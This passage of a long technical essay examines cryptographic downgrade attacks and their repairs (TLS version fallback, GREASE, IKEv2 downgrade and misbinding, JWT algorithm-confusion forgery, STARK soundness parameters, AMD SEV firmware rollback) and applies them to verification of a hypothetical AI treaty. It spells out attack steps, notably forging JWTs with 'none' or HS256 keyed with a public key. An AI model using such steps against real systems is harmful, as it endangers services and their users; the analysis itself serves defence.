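With the older versions prohibited, the only downgrade left is from TLS 1.3 to TLS 1.2. The server's marker covers that case, so RFC 8996 declared the retry signal obsolete. The current edition of the standard, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), advises against retrying with older versions at all. Another IETF document from the same month, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), is meant to stop new protocols from starting out with a legacy option.

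### TLS 1.3 in disguise

None of these repairs made it easier to introduce a new version. So many servers rejected unfamiliar version numbers that the designers of TLS 1.3 stopped using the original version field to negotiate. That field now always reads "TLS 1.2", and the browser lists the versions it supports in an extension, an optional part of the message that older servers are supposed to ignore.

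Middleboxes, which are firewalls and similar devices that inspect traffic between browser and server, caused further trouble. According to Security Boulevard, many of them rejected connections that lacked fields TLS 1.3 had dropped, although the older standards never told them to. In October 2017 *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, a message to the engineers working on the standard, reported that the extra failures caused by TLS 1.3 were minimal at Facebook, about 1.5% in Firefox and about 3.4% in Chrome. The companies measured different groups of users in different ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The message proposed either letting browsers retry with TLS 1.2, just as they had retried with older versions after earlier releases, or changing TLS 1.3 to work with the middleboxes.

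The engineers adapted the TLS 1.3 handshake so that it looks to a middlebox like two programs resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session. The browser now sends a session ID it doesn't need, and both sides send a dummy message left over from TLS 1.2 that has no function in TLS 1.3.

Mozilla tested the disguise on a 2% sample of people using the English-language beta version of Firefox, from late November 2017. About 161,000 browsers completed the test. Each tried every version up to five times, and a version failed only if all five attempts did. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* gives these results:

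| Version | Failure rate | Increase over TLS 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | 1.58% | – |
| TLS 1.3, undisguised draft | 2.91% | 1.33 points |
| TLS 1.3, disguised | 1.63% | 0.05 points |

The disguise removed about 96% of the extra failures, and therefore most of the reason to retry with an older version. Because the cryptography was new both with and without the disguise, this drop is strong evidence that the middleboxes were reacting to how the messages looked.

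Making TLS 1.3 look like an older version could not fix some faults. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (2017) traced one to the web interface of certain Canon printers. Their software used the number 40 for its own extension, and the draft of TLS 1.3 used the same number for the browser's key-exchange values. Canon planned an update, but few people update their printers, so the final standard uses 51 instead.

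A treaty secretariat could disguise a new report format in the same way to get it past old equipment. Its reports would then be labelled as one version but written in another, which could cause trouble in any later dispute over what a site had submitted.

### Sending nonsense to keep upgrades possible

Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, compares the ability to accept new values to a joint that rusts shut if nobody moves it. To keep that ability in constant use, the standard, RFC 8701, reserves sets of values that will never be given a meaning, including 16 version numbers. Browsers add a few at random to the lists they send, and a correct server ignores them. A server that can't cope with unknown values fails while its developers are still testing it, instead of years later when thousands of copies are in use.

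Benjamin adds three rules to make the test harder to evade. The browser should choose the values at random, so that developers can't pass by ignoring one particular number. It should keep the same values for a while, such as for one software release, because an automatic retry could hide an intermittent fault. It also shouldn't retry a failed connection without the meaningless values, since that would let faulty servers remain in use.

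A server may never select one of GREASE's reserved values, so GREASE tests whether equipment tolerates an offer but leaves what happens after the other side accepts to be tested by a real changeover. According to the October 2017 message, offering TLS 1.3 to servers without it was generally safe, and the failures came when the two sides used it. GREASE would probably have missed most of those failures.

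An AI agreement could use both kinds of practice. From the first year, the secretariat could include made-up format numbers in its requests and treat any site that failed to ignore them as needing repair. It could also make a small real change to the format every year or two, even when nothing was wrong with the current one. Honest operators would find their faulty software while little depended on it. An operator that blamed a crash in year seven on the new format would have to explain why its systems had handled every earlier change.

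## IKEv2: what it means for a negotiation to resist downgrade

Engineers mostly repaired TLS one attack at a time. Each repair blocked one known route to a weak mode but didn't show that there were no others. In 2016 Bhargavan and colleagues defined downgrade resistance in a way that lets designers prove a protocol has no such routes. When they applied the definition to protocols in common use, they found a new flaw in version 2 of the Internet Key Exchange (IKEv2), which sets up the encryption for many virtual private networks (VPNs). Engineers are only now repairing the flaw.

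### A toy protocol in which every signature is valid

IKEv2 is based on SIGMA, a design by the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk in which two parties run a Diffie–Hellman exchange and sign it. The exchange takes place in a group, which for present purposes means a particular prime p and number g, or a particular elliptic curve. Bhargavan and colleagues gave SIGMA a simple way to negotiate the group and called the result SIGMA-N. It has four messages:

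1. A sends a list of the groups it supports.
2. B picks one of them and sends its name along with g^y, where y is B's secret exponent.
3. A sends its identity, its own value g^x, and a signature over the chosen group and both values. It adds an authentication code made with a key derived from the shared secret.
4. B sends its identity, a signature over the same three items and a code of its own.

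Suppose A and B both support a strong group and a weak one. An attacker between them deletes the strong group from A's list, so B picks the weak one. The attacker forwards everything else unchanged. Both signatures are valid, because they cover the group that A and B used, and both codes match. In Logjam, the attacker had to forge the final check before the browser gave up. Here the attacker has nothing to forge, so it can record the conversation and break the weak group at any later time.

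In SIGMA-N, B signs the group it chose but not the list it chose from, which lets an outsider choose the group. The protocol still meets the standard cryptographers usually set for an authenticated key exchange, because A and B agree on who they are talking to and which group they are using.

### The definition

Bhargavan and colleagues therefore compare the mode that two parties reached with the mode they should have reached. Each party starts with a configuration, which lists what it will accept, in what order of preference, and whose keys it trusts. The definition uses two functions of a pair of configurations:

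- Nego(c, c′) is the mode that parties with configurations c and c′ settle on when nobody interferes.
- DP(c, c′), the downgrade-protection predicate, is true if the protocol owes protection to a party with configuration c when it talks to a party with configuration c′.

A session is one party's side of one run of the protocol. Two sessions are partners if they have opposite roles and the same identifier, such as the pair of random numbers the two sides exchanged. A session with configuration c is downgraded if it completes, it has a partner with configuration c′, DP(c, c′) is true, and its mode differs from Nego(c, c′). A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker has only a negligible chance of producing such a session.

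In the SIGMA-N attack, Nego returns the strong group, but the session uses the weak one. SIGMA-N can meet the definition only if DP is restricted to pairs of parties that share at most one group and so have nothing to negotiate.

SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines, does much better. When it uses public keys on both sides, the client and the server each sign a hash of everything that determines the mode, including both lists of supported algorithms. This transcript authentication lets DP depend on a party's own configuration alone, so a careful client is protected even if the server still supports a broken key exchange. The proof requires honest signing keys, strong signatures and a hash function without known collisions, but not a strong key exchange. If both parties accept a mode that is completely broken, including its signatures, no cryptographic technique can stop an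 attacker from steering them into it.

Whether a protocol resists downgrade depends on how Nego is specified. Bhargavan and colleagues also consider a looser version of the definition, in which Nego returns a set of equally acceptable modes. SIGMA-N meets it because the attacker can only choose among groups that both parties accept. Similarly, if an AI agreement listed the year-two and year-five report formats as equally valid, an operator that sent the year-two format would not be carrying out a downgrade. The agreement has to rank its methods before anyone can say that a party has evaded the better one.

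### When a weak mode does no harm

Owners of old systems often want to leave a weak mode switched on for the few partners that need it. Bhargavan and colleagues proved a theorem about when this is safe. Let N be the set of modes that the configurations in use could reach without an attacker. Broken modes outside N do not endanger authentication if four conditions hold:

- DP is true for every pair of configurations in use.
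- The protocol authenticates the parties correctly in the modes that its designers consider strong.
- Every session that completes has a real partner.
- The protocol is downgrade secure.

The theorem also gives a bound. With the broken modes still enabled, an attacker's chance of defeating authentication is at most

P(session without a partner) + P(downgrade) + P(defeating authentication in a strong mode).

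If each of these is negligible, so is the sum. A similar theorem covers the secrecy of the session keys.

N covers every pair of configurations in use across all the sites in an agreement. In the year-seven example, some honest sites have only old chips, so the old format is in N and the theorem does not rule out a downgrade to it. The secretariat could apply the theorem separately to the sites with new chips and the sites without them. The old format would then lie outside N for the sites with new chips, but the secretariat would need to know which sites those are.

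Dowling and Stebila had earlier proved a similar result under stricter conditions in *Modelling ciphersuite and version negotiation in the TLS protocol*. Their theorem requires the parties to authenticate the whole negotiation and use a separate long-term key for each mode, but real servers often use the same key for many modes. Dowling and Stebila also showed that browsers' retries with older versions break the guarantee and that the retry signal from Google's engineers restores it.

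### What IKEv2 leaves unsigned

An IKEv2 connection opens with two unencrypted messages. The initiator's message, M1, contains a list of proposals, a Diffie–Hellman value and a random number N_I. The responder's message, M2, contains its choice, its own value and a random number N_R. Both sides then derive session keys, and each sends its identity and a signature in encrypted form. The signatures cover:

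- Initiator: M1, N_R and a code computed from the initiator's identity
- Responder: M2, N_I and a code computed from the responder's identity

In IKEv2, each side signs the first message it sent, but only the random number from the message it received. The responder's signature therefore covers its choice but not the initiator's list. In IKEv1, by contrast, the authentication codes covered the initiator's list but not the responder's choice.

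IKEv2 is still harder to attack than SIGMA-N. The initiator signs its own list, so if the responder received an edited list, the signature wouldn't match. The attacker therefore has to replace the signature, which requires the session keys to get at it and a signing key that the responder trusts.

*Downgrade Prevention for the Internet Key Exchange Protocol Version 2 (IKEv2)* (Smyslov and Patton, 2026) describes two attacks that meet these requirements. In both, the attacker is on the network path between the parties, both parties accept a strong and a weak key exchange, and the attacker can break the weak one while the connection is opening. In the example from Smyslov and Patton's IETF meeting slides, *Draft-smyslov-ipsecme-ikev2-downgrade-prevention*, the weak proposal is P-256 alone, a widely used elliptic curve that a large quantum computer could break. The strong proposal combines P-256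 with ML-KEM, a newer method designed to withstand such a computer. In the first attack, the attacker has a quantum computer and a stolen copy of the initiator's signing key.

1. The initiator offers both proposals and prefers the combination.
2. The attacker deletes the combination from M1 and forwards the rest.
3. The responder sees only P-256 and accepts it. The attacker forwards M2 unchanged.
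4. The attacker breaks the P-256 exchange and derives the session keys.
5. The initiator's policy allows P-256 alone, so it continues. It signs the original M1 and sends the signature in encrypted form.
6. The attacker decrypts the signature, replaces it with a signature over the edited M1, made with the stolen key, and encrypts it again.
7. The responder finds the signature valid and sends its own. That one covers M2 and N_I, which the attacker never changed, so the initiator accepts it too.

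The attacker can now read everything the two sides send. Someone with the initiator's signing key could impersonate the initiator without this extra work, but wouldn't learn what the real initiator wants to send.

If the initiator's first message contains a key-exchange value for a strong method, the attacker forges a reply asking for a value for the weak method instead. IKEv2 leaves the rejected attempt out of the signed record, just as TLS did when browsers retried. The omission is less serious in IKEv2 because the initiator sends its full list of methods again when it retries.

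Bhargavan and colleagues published the second attack, identity misbinding, in 2016. It doesn't require either victim's key. The attacker can use the signing key of any third party that the responder is set up to talk to, and may well be that third party. In step 6, the attacker replaces the initiator's identity as well as the signature. The responder then misidentifies the initiator as the third party, while the initiator correctly identifies the responder, and the attacker reads the traffic between them.

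This makes a suitable key much easier to find. If a gateway accepts 50 partners and each has an independent 1% chance of losing its key in a given year, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting a particular partner's key that year and about a 40% chance of getting at least one. If a treaty secretariat communicated with its members this way, it would depend on the most careless member to keep outsiders from interfering with everyone's inspections.

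### Why a flaw from 2016 became urgent

Bhargavan and colleagues illustrated the attack with a 768-bit Diffie–Hellman group and thought it was arguably feasible then or would be within years. In slides for the 2026 RusCrypto conference, Smyslov calls the 2016 attack theoretical, arguing that IKEv2 defines no parameters weak enough to break in real time. Either way, owners could simply switch off any group they didn't trust.

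That remedy works when everyone can sort algorithms into secure and insecure. Smyslov and Patton point out that this is harder during a migration. P-256 is secure until somebody builds a large enough quantum computer, and many devices support nothing newer, so owners have a good reason to keep accepting it alongside ML-KEM. For years, nearly every carefully run VPN will have the strong and weak options that the attack needs. In 2025 Patton described the quantum version of the attack to the engineers who maintain IKEv2.

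The attack still needs a quantum computer that can break P-256 within the seconds or minutes that the parties will wait. The first machines able to break P-256 may take much longer. An attacker with a slow machine could record P-256 connections and decrypt them later, but could not use this attack to stop two parties from using ML-KEM.

*Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Kampanakis, 2026) specifies how to add ML-KEM to IKEv2. The IETF's write-up of the document mentions "some small controversy about a possible downgrade attack" and defers the problem to Smyslov and Patton's repair. In *draft-ietf-ipsecme-ikev2-mlkem-05 ietf last call Tsvart review*, Rose wanted the weakness described in one place and hoped it would motivate an IKEv3.

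The slides by Smyslov and Patton give VPN owners two options. They can disable P-256-only connections before quantum computers arrive and lose contact with old equipment, or they can repair IKEv2. A compromise would be to accept P-256-only connections except from partners known to support ML-KEM. However, the responder chooses the mode before it learns the initiator's identity. It could drop the connection once the identity arrives, but in the misbinding attack it would check the wrong party's record.

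### The repair

In the repaired protocol, both sides sign both opening messages. If an attacker edits the initiator's list in transit, the responder signs the edited version, and the connection fails because that version doesn't match the list the initiator sent.

Old equipment doesn't support the new rule, so the parties need a way to agree to use it, and an attacker will try to interfere with that agreement too. Each side that supports the rule includes a notice in its opening message, and the responder does so even if it hasn't received one. A party uses the new rule if it has both sent and received the notice.

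Suppose both sides support the repair and the attacker deletes the initiator's notice. The responder falls back to the old rule and signs M2, which contains its own notice. The initiator has both sent and received a notice, so it expects a signature under the new rule and rejects this one. If the attacker also deletes the responder's notice, the initiator uses the old rule too, but the signature still fails because the responder signed M2 with the notice and the initiator received it without. To hide the edits, the attacker would have to forge the responder's signature. One uncompromised signing key between the two parties is therefore enough to prevent the downgrade.

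This protection is weaker in VPNs that authenticate both sides with a single shared secret. An attacker who has that secret can forge both sides' codes, and Smyslov and Patton conclude that the repair can't prevent a downgrade in that case. Signatures have another advantage for an AI agreement. Either party could have produced a code made with a shared secret, so the code can't prove to an outsider which one did.

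If only one side supports the repair, the connection uses the old rule and keeps its flaw. Smyslov and Patton recommend that owners who want to rely on the repair use a local setting that refuses any connection without it. This setting is a floor, and like switching off P-256, it prevents old equipment from connecting.

The repair has two other limits. It shows that nobody changed the list, but not that the responder chose the best item on it. A detected attack also looks exactly like a wrong password or a configuration error, so operators can't tell from their logs which it was. Bu (2026) raised the second point during the review, and the document now states it explicitly.

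Smyslov and Patton's draft of May 2026 has since gone through three more revisions. The latest, dated 1 July, had passed the IETF's review by late November and was waiting for an editor before publication as a proposed standard. On 8 July, Cloudflare's *IPsec downgrade protection (beta)* (2026) announced support for the repair for customers who ask for it and whose equipment supports it. The standard itself remains unrepaired almost eleven years after Bhargavan and colleagues published the flaw, long enough for a ten-year AI agreement to have begun and expired.

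### When one side lies about its configuration

Neither Bhargavan and colleagues nor Smyslov and Patton discuss treaties. The argument from here on is an extrapolation from their definitions, and nobody has formally proved it.

In the year-seven example, let S be the secretariat's configuration, which prefers the new report format and accepts the old one. Let T be the operator's true configuration, with both formats, and D the one it declares, with only the old format. Then:

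- Nego(S, T) = new format
- Nego(S, D) = old format

The operator runs the protocol with configuration D, and the result is the old format. This result matches Nego(S, D), which doesn't take the chips in the racks into account, so the formal definition doesn't count it as a downgrade. Bhargavan and colleagues' model even allows the attacker to choose the configurations with which sessions start, and guarantees only that the outcome will fit them.

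Treating the operator as the attacker instead doesn't help, because in the protocols proved secure, DP is true only if the other party's keys are honest. The protocol therefore doesn't protect the secretariat from a dishonest partner. The theorem also requires every session to have a real partner, but when the government uses the keys it copied from old chips, the secretariat completes a session with no chip at the other end.

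Signing the transcript is still useful because it creates evidence. The secretariat would hold a record, signed by the operator, showing that the secretariat asked for the new format and the operator replied that its chips could not produce it. If inspectors later find new chips that were there at the time, the operator can't claim that nobody asked or that someone altered its answer. The operator has to sign with its own key, not a chip's, for this to work. Bhargavan and colleagues noted that signing the other side's message in IKEv2 would take away some of users' deniability, meaning their ability to say later that a conversation never took place. That may be a drawback for VPN users, but a treaty secretariat would want the operator to be unable to deny the exchange.

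Evidence of this kind can take years to expose a lie. If inspectors have a 5% chance of checking the chips at a particular site in any quarter, they have a 46% chance of exposing the lie within three years. Until they do, the secretariat is accepting forged reports. The prospect of exposure may deter some governments, but a government that expects to gain a decisive lead in three years may take the risk.

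The secretariat has to change its own configuration to prevent the lie from working. Bhargavan and colleagues expect any correct protocol to ensure that a party never ends up in a mode it has disabled, whatever the other party claims to support. If the secretariat accepts only the new format, no declaration can make it use the old one.

| Chips at the site | What the operator declares | Secretariat accepts both formats | Secretariat accepts only the new format |
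|---|---|---|---|
| New | New and old formats | New-format report | New-format report |
| New | Old format only | Old-format report | No report |
| Old | Old format only | Old-format report | No report |

Raising the floor stops the dishonest operator with new chips, but it also cuts off the honest operator with old ones.

The secretariat has an advantage over an IKEv2 responder because it knows which site it is dealing with before the negotiation starts. It can therefore use the signed chip registry to set a separate floor for each site. A site with new chips would have to use the new format, while a site with old chips could use the old one until a fixed date. This divides the sites into groups, as the theorem requires, using information that the operator doesn't control.

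The secretariat also has to decide in advance what happens when a site sends no report. When an IKEv2 connection fails, both parties want to fix it, but an operator with something to hide may be content with a failure. The fallback should be a check that reveals at least as much as the new format would, such as a visit by inspectors within a few days. If the secretariat only recorded the missing report and asked again the next quarter, the operator would do better to send nothing than to forge an old report.

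## Tokens and proofs whose maker names the algorithm

In the year-seven example, the operator lies in reply to a question from the secretariat. A login token or cryptographic proof requires no such exchange. It arrives as a single message, which can name the algorithm for checking it. If the verifier uses that algorithm, the party under inspection chooses the mode alone.

### Two ways to forge a login token

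A JSON Web Token (JWT) is a short text that a server issues when a user logs in and that the user's browser sends back with later requests. Its header names a signature algorithm, its payload contains claims such as "logged in as admin", and its signature covers both. If the signature is valid, the server accepts the claims.

On his website Chosen Plaintext, Tim McLean (2015) described two flaws in many of the software libraries that check JWTs. A library has to know the algorithm before it can check the signature. Many libraries read the algorithm from the token's header, which could have come from anyone because the signature has not yet been checked.

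The first flaw involves "none", an algorithm the JWT standard includes for tokens whose integrity the system has already verified by other means. It is one of two algorithms every library must support. An attacker names "none" in the header, writes any claims in the payload and leaves the signature empty. Some libraries treated such tokens as validly signed. Most now reject "none" if the server has supplied a key, but as McLean pointed out, the attacker can still choose among the other algorithms.

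The second flaw depends on that choice. The other mandatory algorithm, HS256, is a message authentication code (HMAC), so it uses the same secret key to make and check a token, unlike an RSA signature. Many libraries checked both HS256 and RSA tokens with one function, which took a token and a "verification key".

1. A server signs its tokens with RSA. To check a token, it passes the token and its RSA public key to the function.
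2. The attacker obtains the public key, which is no secret.
3. The attacker writes a token with the claims it wants, names HS256 in the header and computes the code with the text of the public key as the secret.
4. The library reads "HS256", uses the public key as an HMAC secret, computes the same code and accepts the token.

The attacker has to reproduce the key text exactly, down to the line breaks, but doesn't have to steal a key or break an algorithm. RSA and HMAC were both secure, so retiring weak algorithms would not have stopped this attack. In Logjam, the signature did not cover the cipher suite. Here the signature does cover the header, but that doesn't stop the attacker, who writes the header first and then computes a matching code.

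McLean's remedy was for the server to tell the library which algorithm to expect. A server that needs several algorithms should have a separate key for each. The token can then include a key ID, which the server uses to look up the key and its algorithm in its own records.

Five years later, the IETF issued similar guidance in RFC 8725, *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020). A library must let the application specify which algorithms to allow, and must refuse all others. Each key must work with exactly one algorithm, and the library must check this every time it uses the key. The library should accept "none" only if the application explicitly requests it.

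Developers still make the same mistakes. On 1 April 2015 a message on the Openwall (2015) security mailing list linked to a patch for PyJWT, a widely used Python library. In May 2026 PyJWT needed another patch. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48526* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, the library accepted the issuer's public key as an HMAC secret if the application allowed both HMAC and public-key algorithms. OSV's *CVE-2026-44699* describes a worse case in LibJWT, a C library. If an RSA key lacked the optional label that names its algorithm and the application took the algorithm from the token's header, LibJWT checked HMAC tokens with an empty key, so an attacker didn't even need the public key.

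An approved list of algorithms is useful only if the software enforces it. NVD's *CVE-2026-5430 Detail*, a US government record from August 2026, describes a login system that accepted algorithms outside its configured list. A secretariat could check for such faults by regularly feeding its own software forged reports that name an unapproved algorithm. The guidance in *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* is under revision, and Sheffer, Hardt and Jones (2026) produced another draft in July.

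### Checking a computation by sampling

A token only records a claim, whereas a succinct proof shows that a particular program produced a particular result. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the program. The prover can usually keep its data hidden, so an operator could use a proof of training to show that a run followed the rules without handing over the model.

Proof of training is still immature, so the best evidence on how such proofs age comes from the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers want computers to check a block of transactions without rerunning them. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that by December 2025 their systems could prove 99% of blocks in under ten seconds on the intended hardware. Many of these systems use STARKs, which rely on hash functions. STARKs are attractive for a long agreement because a quantum computer that could break RSA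 or P-256 would not break them in the same way.

The prover first encodes a record of the computation with a Reed–Solomon code. It treats the record as a polynomial of degree less than k, which k values determine, and evaluates the polynomial at n points. The rate of the code is ρ = k/n, so at rate 1/4 the encoded list is four times as long as the record.

The extra length makes errors easy to find. With k = 2, the polynomials are straight lines, and a valid list might contain a line's heights at eight points. Two different lines cross at most once, so their lists differ in at least seven of the eight places. In general, two different valid lists at rate 1/4 differ in more than three quarters of their places.

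The protocol is designed so that a prover with a false claim ends up with a list that is far from every valid one. The prover commits to its list with a hash, and the verifier looks at a few random places. The full protocol compares these values with shorter lists derived from the first. If the closest valid list agrees with the prover's list in a fraction a of the places, one query misses the problem with probability a, and t independent queries all miss it with probability

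a^t

Soundness means that a false claim passes only with a stated, very small probability. Designers express that probability in bits, where b bits means a probability of 2^(−b).

The prover usually derives the places to query by hashing its own commitment, rather than getting them from a live verifier, so that anyone can check the finished proof later. A cheating prover can therefore change its list slightly, hash it again and repeat until all the queries land where the list looks correct. At b bits of security, this takes about 2^b attempts.

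### One proof, three security levels

A cheating prover can always pick k of its values and fit a polynomial through them, so its list will agree with a valid one in at least a fraction ρ of the places. The error per query therefore can't be lower than the rate ρ. What mathematicians have proved about the code determines how close to ρ we can safely assume the error is.

Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, give three thresholds for how far a list can be from the valid ones. Up to a distance of (1 − ρ)/2, at most one valid list is that close, and this is the unique-decoding range. Up to the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ, there may be several, but only a small number. The last threshold is capacity, 1 − ρ, beyond which the number of nearby valid lists is always exponentially large. The error per query is one minus the distance.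 At rate 1/4 with 64 queries, and counting only query error, the results are:

| Threshold | Distance | Error per query | Soundness with 64 queries | Queries needed for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 3/4 | 1/4 | 128 bits | 64 |
| Johnson bound | 1/2 | 1/2 | 64 bits | 128 |
| Unique decoding | 3/8 | 5/8 | 43 bits | 189 |

All three rows can describe the same proof file. Until late 2025, many projects used the first row, which rested on a conjecture. The second row is proven, up to a small margin. So an operator may advertise 128 bits while a critic vouches for only 64, even if they agree about every detail of the system.

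The difference would matter to a government. At a billion attempts per second, 2^43 attempts take a few hours and 2^64 take 585 years. A million machines at that speed would need about five hours for 2^64, but 2^128 would still be infeasible. But the lower figures are guaranteed minimums, and no known attack comes close to them.

The security that a given number of queries provides depends on the rate. At rate 1/16, 64 queries give 128 bits at the Johnson bound, because the square root of 1/16 is 1/4, so each query contributes 2 bits. But the prover's work is inversely proportional to the rate, as Mohnblatt (2025) explains in *Proximity Gaps*, so the operator would have to do roughly four times as much work.

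Some errors also remain no matter how many queries the verifier makes. To save time, a prover combines many lists into one with random multipliers and tests the combination. An unlucky multiplier can make errors in the lists cancel. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, give an example with lists of about a million values (2^20) and multipliers drawn from a field of 2^128 numbers. The standard bound on the probability of this is 2^20/2^128, or 108 bits of security. Their way of combining lists improves it to about 122 bits. A verifier therefore has to fix the field and the method of combination too.

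### The conjectures that failed

The conjecture behind the first row was about these random combinations. A code has a proximity gap if, whenever one list in a batch is far from valid, nearly every combination of the batch is also far from valid. Many projects assumed the gap held almost up to capacity.

In November 2025 six papers on the subject appeared within a week, and Mohnblatt counts three that disproved the assumption in some form. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted three conjectures:

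- **Correlated agreement up to capacity:** if enough combinations are close to valid, the original lists match valid ones in the same places.
- **Mutual correlated agreement up to capacity:** a stricter version, on which the proof system WHIR relied.
- **List-decodability up to capacity:** only a small number of valid lists lie near any given list. The proof system DEEP-FRI relied on this one.

*On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words* (Diamond and Gruen, 2025) separately refuted the first conjecture, but using codes whose rates shrink towards zero, far below the 1/4 in the example. Some of the people who had proposed that conjecture also worked on the third paper, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025). Below the Johnson bound, that paper cut the proven error from combining lists by a factor of about n, or about 20 bits for lists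 of a million values, according to *On Proximity Gaps for One-Point Algebraic Geometric Codes* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026).

Estimates of the damage vary. Mohnblatt calculated that projects could move to the nearest settings not yet ruled out with proofs 2–3% larger, while moving to proven settings would double proof size. The doubling matches the table, where the Johnson bound requires 128 queries instead of 64. Mohnblatt also estimated that a 100-bit system near the old limit would lose two or three bits to the known counterexamples, and would drop to about 50 bits if only proven security counted. Kadianakis, who works on Ethereum's cryptography, wrote that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80", but he gave no calculation, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

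The position changed again in 2026. In April, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) gave a simple counterexample for a type of code that many proof systems use. In September, Brakensiek and colleagues proved that Reed–Solomon codes over prime fields are list-decodable up to any fixed distance from capacity, and Fernando Jeronimo extended their technique to proximity gaps. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) reports that both results used AI assistance.

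These results are consistent with the counterexamples, which lie in a band below capacity that narrows as the code gets longer, but they don't restore the lost bits. The new bound on the error has the form n^C/q, where q is the size of the field and C is a constant whose value nobody has determined. With lists of n = 2^20 values and a field of size q = 2^128, C = 6 would leave 8 bits of soundness and C = 7 would leave none. As Li and colleagues state it, the corresponding bound on the number of nearby lists has an exponent that grows very rapidly close to capacity.

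The answer also depends on the field. Some proof systems use binary fields because computers handle them efficiently, and *Superpolynomial Lists for Reed-Solomon Codes over Binary Extension Fields* (2026) shows that the number of nearby codewords can grow faster than any polynomial over these fields. Chiesa and colleagues cite a related result that rules out a general error bound of the form n^C/q for such fields. An agreement that copied common practice in October 2025 would have recorded 128 bits for a proof whose usable guarantee is now at most 64 bits.

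### A minimum level and a common calculator

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds much of the blockchain's development, decided to count only proven security. Kadianakis argued that someone who could forge a proof could create money from nothing. He also announced soundcalc, a tool that estimates a system's security from its parameters and the latest published bounds, so that every team's figure rests on the same assumptions. The foundation set three deadlines for 2026:

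| Original deadline | Minimum proven security | Maximum proof size |
|---|---|---|
| End of February | None, but teams enter their systems in soundcalc | – |
| End of May | 100 bits | 600 KiB |
| End of December | 128 bits | 300 KiB |

The size limits matter because extra queries make proofs larger, and a team under pressure to shrink its proofs could otherwise give up security. In February, *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the last deadline to early December to leave time for review. It also asked each team for a paper on how the parts of its system fit together, since the whole can be unsound even if every part is sound.

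The Ethereum Foundation offered a prize for settling the conjectures, and Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) set out the open questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*. As late as August, the foundation acknowledged in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) that deployed systems had their full 128-bit guarantee only if the conjectures were true.

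An AI agreement could also set its floor in proven bits. If the treaty required 64 queries at rate 1/4, the parties would have to amend it whenever a conjecture behind that number failed. With a floor of 128 proven bits, the secretariat could instead update the calculator and require 128 queries from the next reporting period, as long as the other errors were small enough. Ethereum's teams have reason to want an accurate calculator, because their users would lose money to a forged proof. An inspected party may prefer a lenient one, so the secretariat has to run the calculator and decide which mathematical results it includes.

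A higher floor does not strengthen proofs already on file. A 64-query proof from year two would keep its weaker guarantee, and a government that had privately found an attack before then could have forged it. The secretariat could ask for a new proof of the same training run, but only if the agreement had required operators to keep the records needed to make one.

### Where the parameters should come from

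A proof file can specify its own rate and number of queries, just as a token specifies its own algorithm. If the secretariat's software took both from the file, a cheating operator could choose five queries at rate 1/4. The operator's false list can agree with a valid one in a quarter of the places, so each attempt passes all five queries with probability about (1/4)^5, or 1 in 1,024. The operator would make about a thousand attempts in private and submit one that passed. Including the parameters in the hash wouldn't prevent this, because the operator really did use five queries.

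The parameters belong either in the verification key, which specifies the program a proof must be about, or in a written policy that the software enforces. They include the field, the rate, the number of queries, the hash function and the way the prover combines lists. The verifier also has to fix the program and the declared inputs, since an operator could otherwise submit a sound proof about a different training run.

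The Ethereum Foundation applied this rule in a public contest it launched in August. Contestants use AI agents to prove better soundness bounds for one particular code. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The foundation fixed the theorem and its parameters in advance, and a program rejects any submission whose theorem differs.

A proof can still include a label identifying the verification key it was made for, like the key ID in a token. Separate keys prevent the kind of confusion that affected JWT libraries, but they don't prevent a downgrade. If the secretariat accepts one key for 64 queries and another for 128, a cheating operator will label its proof for 64. The secretariat therefore has to select the key itself, just as it would set each site's floor, and stop accepting each key on its retirement date. It can compare the label with its own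 choice and should fail the check if they differ.

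## AMD server processors: old firmware behind a current attestation

A secretariat that chooses its own algorithms and keys can still receive a false attestation report if the device that signs it runs flawed software. Processors that produce these reports run firmware, built-in software that the manufacturer can update. When the manufacturer fixes a flaw, its signature on the older version remains valid, so the machine's owner may be able to reinstall that version, which is called a rollback.

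In 2019, researchers broke AMD's first attestation design for server processors. AMD replaced it, and researchers have since broken the replacement on the first chips that had it. This matters for an AI agreement because NVIDIA's AI chips need a processor from AMD or Intel to run in their protected mode.

### Why a report needs a version number

AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), introduced in 2016, encrypts the memory of virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical server) so that the server's operator can't read it. A small security processor inside the main chip holds the encryption keys and signs attestation reports. Each report contains a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. In an AI agreement, that software might be the program that logs a training run, and the secretariat would check the hash before trusting the log.

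The signature shows that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. But the security processor's firmware writes the report, so someone who exploits a flaw in that firmware can insert any hash. The secretariat therefore needs to know which firmware version wrote the report. The signing key has to depend on that version, because an attacker who controls old firmware could simply write the newest version number in a version field.

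### One key for the life of the chip

In the original SEV, each chip computed its signing key from a secret that AMD had burned into the chip's fuses, a kind of memory that can only be written once. The key stayed the same for the life of the chip, whatever firmware the chip ran.

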